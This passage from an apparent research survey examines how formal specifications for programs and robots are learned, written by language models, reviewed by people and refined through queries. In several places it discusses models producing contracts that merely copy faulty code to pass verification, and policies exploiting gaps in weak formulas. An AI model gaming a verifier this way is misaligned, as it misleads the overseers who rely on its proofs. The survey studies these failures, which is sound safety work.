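| Verification passes, contract follows the faulty code | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Verification passes, contract is too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Could not be classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
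| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Only about a quarter of the programs received a contract classified as faithful. GPT-5.5 produced far more valid contracts than the other two models, but hardly any more that were classified as faithful. Its contracts were often too complex for the method to classify, so some of its 303 unclassified contracts may be faithful. The method labels each contract by running it on up to 40 test cases, and its labels agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample.

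Across the three models, 185 contracts let a faulty program pass. Of these, 111 followed the code and 74 were too weak. Those that follow the code are harder to catch because they can be long, specific and provable. Wrong acceptance was still fairly rare, at 4 to 9 per cent of the programs.

The same study suggests why a reward for verification would make this worse. On 500 correct programs, contracts verified in 22.7 per cent of cases when the models were given only the code, and in 18.5 per cent when they were also given the English description. In one problem, the description defined a shape recursively and the code used the closed formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a recursive contract from the description, and the verifier couldn't prove that it matched the code. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the contract, which verified immediately. Copying is the easiest way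 to get a proof, and it works just as well when the formula is wrong.

Wang and colleagues had models revise their contracts over several rounds using the verifier's feedback. This is a milder form of optimisation than training, which they did not try on this task. The feedback raised the share of successful contracts for faulty programs from 25 to 29.5 per cent overall. For GPT-5.5, however, the share of faithful contracts peaked after one round and then declined. If the code is wrong, a failed verification may be the right result, and a model that keeps revising can turn a faithful contract into one that describes the bug. A method that used ordinary-language reasoning instead of formal contracts predicted more accurately whether code met its requirement.

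### Compared with specifications written by people

None of this shows that machines write worse specifications than people do. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine specifications on 164 small programming problems. Experts wrote and cross-checked a specification for each problem in Rocq, a proof assistant, and six language models wrote their own from the problem description and a correct program. To pass, a specification had to provably accept the correct outputs in a large set of tests. It failed if the researchers' proof system could show that it also accepted a wrong output.

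The best specification writer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46 problems. When the same model served as the prover for the experts' specifications, it could prove all the correct test cases for only 50 of the 164. The other 114 failures almost certainly reflect the prover's limits rather than the experts' mistakes, which makes it harder to compare the model's specifications with the experts'. In a separate test, each model acted as its own prover, and replacing its specifications with the human ones raised the pass rate by about five percentage points on average.

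Most of the machine-written specifications that failed did so for harmless reasons. Of Gemini's 164, 36 didn't compile, and the other models did worse. Among the specifications that passed the correct cases, Yang and colleagues found none that provably accepted a wrong output. That is encouraging, but they tested only ten wrong outputs per problem, and they attempted a proof only if a language model first judged that the specification accepted the output. The models were also given a correct program, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' main test.

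*SpecGuard* reports a more favourable comparison. On 187 competition-style problems with human-written reference specifications, 180 of the generated specifications were provably equivalent to the reference. The problems state exactly what the function should return, and both the language and the proof method differ from those in Yang and colleagues' study. Current models can evidently match a careful human on short, well-defined tasks, but the warehouse designers' instruction to "be careful around people" is not well defined.

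Models also write rules for LLM agents, a case closer to that of the robot. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a framework that enforces safety rules while such an agent runs. It tests how well a language model can generate the rules and how well rules generalise to other situations. Its other two research questions concern how effective the framework is across domains and how much time it adds. None of the four covers what an agent would do after training against the rules.

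### Nontrivial contracts that are wrong

The filters work best on specifications that require almost nothing. Fixed rules catch the postcondition "true", and a lazy program shows that "the result is nonnegative" is too weak. A weak contract for finding the largest number in a list is harder to catch. Suppose it requires only that the result be no smaller than any element. No constant satisfies this for every list of natural numbers, so a model that tries only constants and empty arrays will let the contract through. But a program that returns the sum of the list satisfies it and gives the wrong answer for most lists. An exploiter that tried more kinds of program would find this one, and a model in training might too.

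A contract that describes faulty code can pass all of these tests, because it isn't trivial, lazy programs don't satisfy it, and it rejects every output except the one the faulty program produces. To detect it, a person or a model that reads the requirement separately must compare the contract with the requirement. For this reason, SpecGuard doesn't show the tests to the instance that writes the specification. But the same underlying model plays all three roles, so if it misreads an ambiguous sentence the same way each time, the translations may agree and both be wrong.

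A warehouse robot that takes the lazy solution and never leaves its charger satisfies G(bay → slow), but it also satisfies the intended formula, G(person → slow), so it does not exploit the difference between them. Safety rules usually permit doing nothing, and the robot moves because it is rewarded for deliveries.

Tests built from altered recordings, as in SpecRL, would even favour the wrong formula. Suppose engineers take the 20 demonstrations and change the robot's speed from slow to fast at various steps in the bay. When a person is near, both formulas reject the altered trace. When the bay is empty, the learned formula, G(bay → slow), rejects it, but the intended one, G(person → slow), accepts it. If every altered trace counts as wrong behaviour, the learned formula gets a perfect score and the intended one doesn't. Huang and colleagues can treat every altered output as wrong because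 their programs are deterministic and could not have produced it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the demonstrations, because the operator could have driven fast through the empty bay.

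## Can people tell whether a formula says what they meant?

Only someone who knows what the designer intended can judge whether a formula matches it. Supporters of learned formulas often say the formulas' main advantage over neural networks is that people can read them and make this judgment. A person can read G(bay → slow), notice that it doesn't mention people and reject it, whereas nobody can approve a network by reading its weights. If reviewers did this reliably, errors in the learning step would matter much less, because reviewers would catch them before anyone used the formulas in a proof.

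Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can tell whether a formula matches what they meant. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Only three of the 25 cited any social science to support their methods, and none had tested its specifications on anyone but its own authors. A few earlier experiments had examined how people read formal notations, but all the participants had some training in the subject.

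### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and, to include some experts, from formal methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

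- The specification is valid, because blue wins in every plan that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

A specification that lets blue lose has false accepts. Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text with every symbol spelled out, or as decision trees, which several learning algorithms produce.

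On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid even when they were not. On valid specifications they were right significantly more often than wrong, but on specifications that allowed blue to lose, they were wrong significantly more often than right. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed.

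Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but they were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong.

Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification significantly affected participants' scores. Participants preferred the English text but did not score significantly higher with it. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so complexity may still matter for longer ones. Notation does seem to matter when people write rules. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people formalised compliance rules more accurately with ready-made patterns than with LTL (*Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal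 logic*, 2019).

### Asking reviewers to produce examples

If people approve a formula after imagining one good run, making them look for bad ones might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 55 participants, who judged ten cases each. A blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid" this time, so random guessing would give 50 per cent and the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent.

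Participants in two of the groups had to draw runs to support their answers. They had to draw three runs that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software rejected any run that violated the specification. A control group answered without having to draw runs.

| Group | Mean accuracy (standard deviation) | Mean time |
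|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% (13 points) | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% (16 points) | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% (16 points) | 40 minutes |

Every group did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing runs roughly doubled the time taken. These figures exclude eight participants who had given up. Hurley and colleagues also found that accuracy did not depend significantly on whether a specification was valid, so the affirmation bias did not clearly reappear. However, their experiment collected far fewer answers and could have missed a moderate bias.

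The drawings suggest why the exercise helped so little. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When the specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than participants who answered correctly. Those who answered wrongly had often understood the constraints, found winning runs and concluded that the specification was valid. Three winning runs cannot establish this, because a single losing run that satisfies the specification makes it invalid. Some of those who answered correctly had drawn a run that the specification forbade, which does not show that the specification is invalid.

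One participant used a different strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the specification left it no way to get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the target in time. Trained policies don't try to get caught, but optimisation pushes them towards whatever high-reward behaviour a formula permits. The participant was therefore asking roughly the right question about a formula to be used in training.

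### Common misreadings

Some of the difficulty is in reading the formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 29 researchers who had met LTL before and three successive groups of students (90, 57 and 11 people) from a university logic course. Two of the paper's authors had earlier attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL and made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

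Readers can test themselves on four formulas based on the survey and on the quiz that Greenman and colleagues made from it. A panel has a red light and a blue light, and each can be on or off at every step. What does each formula require?

- red
- red U blue
- (red U blue) ∧ G red
- G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))

The formula "red" requires only that the red light be on at the first step. Some students thought a trace satisfied it if the light came on later, as if the formula began with F.

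The formula "red U blue" requires the blue light to come on at some point. Many people think it also allows the red light to stay on forever without the blue light coming on. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when translating formulas into English, as did nine of the 11 students in the last group and two of the researchers.

The formula "(red U blue) ∧ G red" means that the red light is always on and the blue light comes on at some point. Some respondents thought nothing could satisfy it, because they assumed the red light must turn off when the blue one comes on.

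The last formula requires the red light to blink forever once it has come on, but it also holds vacuously if the light never comes on. Eight respondents wrote that the light blinks forever. Greenman and colleagues interpret this mistake as a kind of confirmation bias, and suggest that people might have avoided it if the question had also asked for a trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it.

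Overall, the researchers made mistakes in 15 per cent of their translations from LTL into English, and the last two groups of students in 23 and 24 per cent. Writing formulas was harder, with the researchers getting 28 per cent wrong and both groups of students 47 per cent. So people who struggle to write a correct formula can often still read one, which is mildly encouraging for having them review formulas that an algorithm wrote.

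But one common misreading could hide a common error of the learning algorithms. When respondents made mistakes with the operators G and F in translating formulas into English, they more often added an operator that wasn't there than ignored one that was. Learning algorithms can drop these operators, as when Fahim and colleagues' method returned ¬q instead of G ¬q. A reviewer who misreads ¬q as "never q" will approve it, thinking it is the rule she wants.

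Misreading can't fully explain the low scores, because the English version in Siu and colleagues' experiment spelled out every symbol and accuracy did not rise significantly. The warehouse formula G(bay → slow) is also easy to read correctly, but to reject it, the reviewer has to think of a person standing outside the bay.

### Why a bias towards approval matters for learned formulas

The algorithm already checked that G(bay → slow) allows all 20 recordings, so a reviewer who approves the formula because it allows an imagined ordinary delivery is only repeating that check. Designers need reviewers mainly to find the false accepts that good recordings can't reveal, but Siu and colleagues' participants were least accurate when judging specifications with false accepts.

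Someone who writes a formula by hand at least has the intent in mind, but when a formula is learned from data, the review may be the first time anyone compares it with the intent.

The size of the bias is uncertain. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed answers to Greenman and colleagues' questions about whether a particular trace satisfied a formula. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones except in one set of traces that violated the formula. This suggests the same bias, but much less strongly than Siu and colleagues' own experiment does. Hurley and colleagues' result shows no clear bias.

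A simple calculation shows why accuracy alone can't settle how useful a reviewer is. Suppose that 30 per cent of learned formulas contain a dangerous false accept. A lenient reviewer approves 80 per cent of the sound formulas and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. Among the formulas that she approves, the dangerous share is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24 per cent.

Her approval has lowered the risk only from 30 to 24 per cent. A strict reviewer approves 40 per cent of the sound formulas and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones, so his approval lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 0.06 / 0.34, or about 18 per cent. Yet on an equal mix of sound and dangerous formulas, both reviewers are right 60 per cent of the time. The strict reviewer also sends back most of the sound formulas, which wastes time but doesn't put anybody in danger.

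These rates are invented. A more realistic case uses Hurley and colleagues' overall accuracy of 65 per cent, assuming it applies equally to sound and dangerous formulas. Approval then lowers the risk of a dangerous gap from 30 to about 19 per cent. That makes approval useful evidence, but nearly one in five approved formulas would still have a dangerous gap, even if a system were proved to satisfy them.

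### Would real reviewers do better?

These experiments probably underestimate how well careful professionals would review specifications. Only 13 of the 62 people in the first experiment and 7 of the 55 in the second rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. In Greenman and colleagues' study, researchers made fewer mistakes than students. Siu and colleagues also cite Vinter and colleagues, who found that years of experience best predicted how accurately people interpreted specifications in Z, another formal language.

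Experts would therefore probably score higher, but it is hard to say by how much. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods rarely practise checking specifications by hand, and suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance may be more useful. The familiar group was also highly confident even when wrong, which is a concern because a confident expert is less likely to ask for a second opinion. If companies let customers reprogram their own robots, most of the people approving the new rules will not be experts.

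A more serious objection is that participants had to work out whether a specification and a map together guaranteed a win, rather than compare a formula with their own intent. Whether a win is guaranteed is a logical question that a computer could answer. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that one can regard this task as verification, and explain that they needed a clear goal to score the answers objectively. They argue that if people can't validate a specification against such a simple goal, they will probably do worse with vaguer ones such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

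That doesn't necessarily follow, because Hurley and colleagues made the formulas harder on purpose. They wrote every constraint in absolute grid positions, since a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from a hostile player" would have made the task trivial. G(person → slow) looks more like that kind of rule. A warehouse manager also knows that people walk through the corridors, so she can see without calculating grid positions that a rule about the bay doesn't protect them.

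Familiar words can mislead too. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and his co-workers found that people reading a specification about real things fell back on everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic. The manager may read "bay" and think of the people who usually work there. The experiments don't show which of these effects is stronger.

In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people wrote formal specifications and then tended to disagree that these captured what they had intended. The researchers had generated example demonstrations from 12 formulas. At least 80 per cent of participants included each of three of these formulas in their own specifications, but no more than 20 per cent included any of the other nine. Specifications that the researchers inferred from demonstrations were more reliable than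 those that people wrote directly, which favours learning. The ratings also show that people can sense when their own formula falls short, but finding out what somebody else's formula wrongly permits is harder.

Real reviewers also have tools, colleagues and more than one session. The feedback group in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had a tool that checked runs against the formula. It made no significant difference, but it could only check runs that participants thought of. Hurley and colleagues suggest software that finds edge cases and shows them to the reviewer, which would help with the harder part, thinking of which runs to check. Reviewers could also judge example behaviours instead of formulas, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), although that paper leaves a study with human users to future work.

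As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The closest recent result, from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), is more encouraging. People without training in logic used an interface to ask temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour, and they generally understood the queries and the answers. About 90 per cent of their errors came from confusing the positions of cars, such as "behind" and "in front of", or misunderstanding constraints on what could happen during a run. They usually ignored these constraints, which are the most important part of a safety formula.

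### What high ratings measure

Programmers seem much happier with machine-written specifications in a study from *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that writes specifications for C programs. Seventeen master's and doctoral students, all trained in the specification language, reviewed 14 functions. Each function came with five specifications, four written by different tools and one by hand as a reference, and the students did not know which was which. They rated each specification from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

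| Source of the specification | Helps understanding | Captures intended functionality | Recall on the whole benchmark, with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| Handwritten reference | 3.99 | 3.95 | – |

Ma and colleagues use recall to measure how strong the generated specifications are compared with handwritten ones. The students noticed when a specification was poor, since they gave AutoSpec the lowest possible rating more than 70 per cent of the time. But they did not rate SpecGen and SpecSyn significantly differently from the handwritten reference, even though both tools fell well short of full recall on the benchmark. The students may not have missed any weaknesses, because every tool had produced a specification for the 14 functions they saw, and these functions may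 have been easier than average.

The ratings don't measure whether people can find errors. Suppose a specification describes a bank transfer correctly except that it allows the balance to become negative. A student could reasonably give it 4 out of 5, because it captures most of what the function should do. But an engineer deciding whether to rely on a proof that code satisfies it should reject it. To measure this ability, researchers would have to include both correct specifications and ones with known errors, and count how often people reject each kind. Siu and colleagues did this, but Ma and colleagues asked only for ratings.

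The students also read each specification next to the code. If they inferred the program's purpose from the code, they could give a high rating to a specification that faithfully describes a bug. This risk is realistic because Wang and colleagues found that language models sometimes write such specifications.

A smaller study has a similar limitation. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students completed verification tasks both by hand and with a specification generator. They succeeded more often and finished faster with the generator. Each task came with tests that passed only if the specification was correct, so the students didn't have to spot a wrong specification themselves. The warehouse robot's designers would have such a test only if someone had already thought of a person in the corridor.

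## What can be done when several formulas still fit the data?

The 20 warehouse recordings fit G(bay → slow), G(person → slow) and G((person ∨ bay) → slow). The last formula requires the robot to be slow whenever it is in the bay or near a person. A learner can keep the whole candidate set, meaning every formula in the chosen language that agrees with the data so far, instead of returning just one. Designers can then answer questions until one formula remains, or engineers can plan behaviour that satisfies many of the candidates.

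### Membership and equivalence queries

In 1987 Dana Angluin described an algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target automaton accepts a given trace. An equivalence query checks whether a complete hypothesis agrees with the target on every trace. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a trace that the hypothesis and the target classify differently.

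When the target is an existing program, engineers can answer membership queries by running it and approximate equivalence queries with many tests. When the target is a designer's intent, the designer has to answer the queries herself. She can answer a membership query such as "May the robot drive past this person at full speed?" without knowing any logic. But an equivalence query such as "Is G(bay → slow) exactly what you meant?" is the validation problem itself. To answer yes, she must be sure that no trace separates the formula from her intent, and to answer no, she must produce such a trace. Somebody who could do this reliably would already know the intended formula, or something equally precise, and would hardly need the learner. People reviewing formulas in experiments were far from reliable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* therefore uses no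 equivalence queries.

### Distinguishing traces

The learner can compare two candidate formulas by searching for a distinguishing trace, which satisfies one and violates the other. The designers then judge whether the behaviour in that trace is acceptable, rather than whether a formula is right. Either answer eliminates one of the two formulas, along with every other candidate inconsistent with that answer.

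A computer can find these traces automatically by translating both formulas into automata, running them side by side, and searching for the shortest trace that one accepts and the other rejects. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent and the learner can discard one without asking anyone.

In the warehouse, a run in which the robot passes a person in the corridor at full speed satisfies G(bay → slow) and violates G(person → slow). The designers call the run unacceptable, which rules out the first formula but not the second. Their answer also doesn't rule out G((person ∨ bay) → slow), which the run also violates. To eliminate that formula, the learner needs to ask about a second run, in which the robot drives fast through an empty bay, which the designers would allow.

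The designers can judge the two runs from drawings or simulations, without carrying out either one. Their answers can therefore provide examples of bad behavior that would be too dangerous to record.

If each answer halves the candidate set, a million candidates need about 20 answers, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. But halving requires traces that about half the candidates accept, and such traces may not exist. Suppose each candidate says that a door opens only for one particular four-digit code. A question about one code eliminates a single candidate if the answer is no, so it may take 9,999 questions to find the right code. The general guarantee in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, which allows for such cases, is that the number of questions will be at most one less than the number of non-equivalent candidates.

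### How many questions the learner needed

The same paper reports much lower numbers in practice. Its learner starts with ten labelled traces, lists every formula up to a size limit that fits them, and then queries a teacher about traces that distinguish between those formulas. The test set contained 36 target formulas, and the teacher was a program that had access to the target. For targets where any sequence of events was possible, the learner needed 6.2 further answers on average. In four simulated environments, including an office and a taxi service, it needed 2.5.

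For the largest targets, the learner generated about 3.9 million formulas per run and used 20.9 labelled traces on average, including the first ten, which it picked at random. If each trace eliminated half of the remaining candidates, narrowing 3.9 million formulas to one would take about 22 traces. The learner therefore did about as well as halving would, although many of the formulas were probably equivalent.

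The learner found the target in every run, but only when it compared its current formula with all the remaining candidates. A quicker version stopped when the three highest-ranked candidates produced no question. Depending on the ranking, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 runs on arbitrary traces and in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments. On arbitrary traces, the worst ranking put the formulas most similar to the current one first. These were often the current formula written differently, so the learner stopped although other candidates still disagreed with it.

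Random tests of the final formula did not reliably catch these failures. On arbitrary traces, 60 tests per formula exposed all 44 failures, but in the environments, 300 tests exposed only 21 of 135. The undetected formulas disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2 per cent of random runs. They may still be unsafe, because a policy trained for reward may learn to reach exactly the situations that random actions rarely reach.

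In the environments, the learner asked only about runs that could actually happen, which reduces the number of questions needed. A taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are the same requirement there. But the saving depends on the model of the environment. Suppose the warehouse model, like the recordings, has people only in the bay. G(person → slow) and G((person ∧ bay) → slow) then agree on every run the model allows, so the learner treats them as equivalent and never asks about the corridor. A preference for short formulas would happen to favour the right one here, but the designers would do better to let the software place people anywhere when it generates questions.

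The learner could also ask for hints in ordinary language, such as whether something required was missing. Correct hints reduced the number of labelled traces by up to 16 per cent. When the learner used a wrong hint to exclude candidates, its success rate fell to between 54 and 74 per cent. Wrong hints did not cause this drop when the learner used them only to decide which candidates to compare first.

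### Candidates from a language model

Listing every formula soon becomes impractical as the size limit rises. At a limit of nine, one run of this learner generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A language model can propose a few plausible candidates instead.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, ask a model for five translations of an English sentence about a Java method. Their tool runs tests to see which translations the code satisfies. A language model also translates each one back into English and scores how well it covers the original sentence. Among the translations that score well enough, the tool keeps the best one that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates. If both exist, it looks for a case on which they differ and asks the user about it. For example, one sentence required a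 list to hold the inserted element at the chosen position. Two translations differed when the element was null, Java's marker for a missing value, so the tool asked about that case.

The tool seldom needed to question the user. With the open model GPT-oss, Liu and colleagues count 15 of 541 tasks in which the tool reached this stage and at least one of the two translations was right. It chose a right one in 13 of these. A program with access to the reference assertion played the user. The researchers say a larger study is needed to learn how often such questions arise.

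More often, the correct translation was missing. In 64 of the 541 tasks, none of the five translations was equivalent to the reference, so no question about them could have led to the right one. These tasks make up about three quarters of the 83 that ended without a correct assertion. Stronger models had the same problem on a sample of 96 tasks, where GPT-5.5 produced no correct translation for eight and Claude Opus 4.8 produced none for seven.

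### Test cases written before the formula

Engineers can also collect examples before anyone writes a formula, then check each formula against them. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025), GPT-5 wrote such examples as test cases from English requirements. The requirements came from four small models in Alloy, a language for specifying structures such as a university's records. They described how things may be related at one moment, not how behaviour may unfold over time. When the prompt included a few worked examples, 247 of the 258 test cases were valid.

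The researchers ran the tests against thousands of wrong formulas that students had submitted. With one acceptable and one unacceptable example per requirement, the tests missed 38 per cent of the wrong formulas on average. With five of each, they missed 6.4 per cent, but they caught every wrong formula for only five of the 35 requirements in that comparison.

One requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5's acceptable example had an enrolled student, and its unacceptable one had an enrolled professor who was not a student. The most common wrong formula, that no professor is enrolled, classifies both examples correctly but wrongly rejects an enrolled person who is both a professor and a student. "Professor" and "not a student" are confounded in these examples, as "bay" and "person" are in the warehouse recordings.

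For most of the requirements, two acceptable and two unacceptable examples would have been enough to catch every wrong formula. But Cunha and Macedo found this out through a search that used the wrong formulas, and they consider choosing such examples without them extremely difficult or even impossible. A learner with a set of candidate formulas has an advantage because it can use the rival formulas to choose its examples.

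The model can also misread a requirement the way people do. Given "A professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 repeatedly took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had. The reference formula covers only professors who teach a course together. As with SpecGuard's translations, a formula and tests written by the same model could therefore agree on the wrong meaning.

### How people respond to such questions

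In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user has the final say on whether a specification is right, so tools should get as much information as possible from each question. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, applies this to code. A language model writes several candidate programs, and the tool looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the tool discards the programs that keep duplicates.

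In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, having to think of their own runs did not significantly improve people's accuracy. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results fit the idea that people judge examples better than they invent them. The developers worked on benchmark problems, judging a function's output for a given input. Judging a robot's run is harder because it may contain hundreds of steps.

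Experts can benefit from generated examples too. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong, for the problem of finding the common elements of two lists. It required the result to have no duplicates and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. An automated check showed that an empty result always satisfies these requirements, even when the lists have elements in common.

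### Wrong answers and questions nobody can answer

If a learner eliminates every formula inconsistent with an answer, it will discard the intended one the first time the designer answers incorrectly. If she answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and her mistakes are independent, the chance that 20 answers are all correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to about 86 per cent, but requires 60 answers. Repetition doesn't help if she has misunderstood the question, because she will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

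Questions avoid the faulty recordings that Fahim and colleagues try to allow for. When a learner constructs the trace for a question, the trace has no recording errors, so only the verdict can be wrong.

The shortest trace on which two formulas differ can be hard to judge because it may show a situation nobody has thought about. In one example from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, the user has to judge a run in which a robot picks up an object and delivers it in the same step. In the warehouse, the trace might show a person behind a glass wall, and the designers may never have decided whether that counts as near. Long traces are also hard to judge. "Deliver eventually" and "deliver within 1,000 steps" differ only on runs of more than 1,000 steps, which few people would watch to the end.

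TiCoder lets users answer that the correct output is undefined. A learner of temporal formulas could similarly let users answer "don't know" about a trace, but formulas that differ only on traces with that answer would all remain candidates.

A plain yes or no can also mislead the learner about why the designers accepted or rejected a run. For example, the designers might reject a simulation in which the robot drives fast through an empty bay because it scrapes a shelf. If no candidate formula mentions shelves, the learner eliminates the better formula, G(person → slow), because it allows the run, and keeps G(bay → slow), which forbids it. A follow-up question in ordinary language could prevent this if somebody checks whether the available propositions can express the reply.

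### Planning for several formulas at once

When nobody is available to answer questions, or the answers still leave several candidate formulas, engineers can give each candidate a probability and plan for all of them. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has only seen a teacher put dishes on a table before cutlery. The order may be a social convention or a coincidence, but a robot that puts the dishes first is right in either case.

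A run either satisfies a single formula or violates it, but "satisfying" a whole distribution can mean several things. Suppose the warehouse candidates and their probabilities are:

- G(bay → slow): 0.7
- G(person → slow): 0.2
- G((person ∧ ¬bay) → ¬slow): 0.1

The last formula absurdly requires the robot to drive fast past anybody outside the bay. It fits the recordings only because they never show the robot passing anybody there. If somebody steps into the corridor, the robot can't satisfy all three formulas. Driving slowly both in the bay and near the person satisfies the first two, which have a combined probability of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Driving slowly in the bay but fast past the person satisfies the first and third, which have a combined probability of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

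Shah and colleagues define four criteria for choosing between such plans:

| Criterion | What the plan has to do | Speed past the person |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfy the single most probable formula | Either |
| Maximum coverage | Satisfy as many formulas as possible, ignoring their probabilities | Either, since both plans satisfy two |
| Minimum regret | Satisfy formulas with the highest total probability | Slow (0.9 against 0.8) |
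| Chance constraint | Keep the likeliest formulas until they cover at least 1 − δ, then minimise regret over these | Slow for δ = 0.15, either for δ = 0.4 |

For minimum regret, the exact score of a run is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies minus the total probability of those it violates. The slow plan scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the fast plan scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the chance constraint, δ is the risk of ignoring the right formula that the designers are willing to accept. At δ = 0.4, the formulas the planner keeps need a total probability of at least 0.6, so it keeps G(bay → slow) and drops the other two.

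Minimum regret protects the person here even though the right formula has a probability of only 0.2. Slowing down in the corridor also satisfies the more probable formula, so the planner doesn't have to choose between them. But if the last two probabilities were swapped, the robot would drive fast past the person.

Maximum coverage can go wrong in a different way, by leaving the most likely formula unsatisfied. In one of the paper's examples, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 are compatible with each other but not with a third, which has a probability of 0.8. An agent trained for maximum coverage satisfied the first two and ignored the third. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts whose wishes should count equally, and minimum regret when a learner infers the formulas from demonstrations.

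All the weighted criteria depend on reasonable probabilities. If the learner rated the wrong formula a trillion times more probable than the right one, as in the earlier comparison with random driving, a chance constraint would drop the right one at any practical δ. A planner that only minimises regret would still slow down for the person, because doing so slightly increases the covered probability. But even a tiny reward for faster deliveries would outweigh that gain.

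### Setting a dinner table

Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a robot arm that had to put eight objects on a table. It could place them in any order, except that a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl had to be stacked in that sequence. A learner had used 30 demonstrations to produce a distribution over 25 formulas, in which the true formula was only the fourth most likely.

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering rules. A robot that planned for it alone broke the order in 8 of 20 physical runs and in about half of 20,000 simulated ones. When the robot instead planned to minimize regret over the whole distribution of formulas, it made no mistakes in 20 physical runs and three in the 20,000 simulated ones. This is good evidence that planning for the whole distribution can compensate for a learner's ranking the wrong formula first.

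With δ = 0.3, the planner used only the three most likely formulas, which did not include the true one. The robot still made just 13 mistakes in 20,000 simulated runs, presumably because the three formulas together contained the rules that mattered.

Caution made the behaviour less varied. There are 6,720 correct orders for placing the objects. In the simulated runs, the minimum-regret policy used 1,962 different orders, while the policy with δ = 0.3 used 4,882. The order in which a robot lays a table matters little, but in the warehouse the same caution would delay deliveries. Each additional candidate formula can add another restriction, until the robot can hardly do its job or the restrictions contradict each other.

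Planning also takes more computation as the set of formulas grows. The automaton for the most likely formula had 193 states, compared with 3,025 for all 25 formulas. In the worst case, the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas.

### Asking in order to be less cautious

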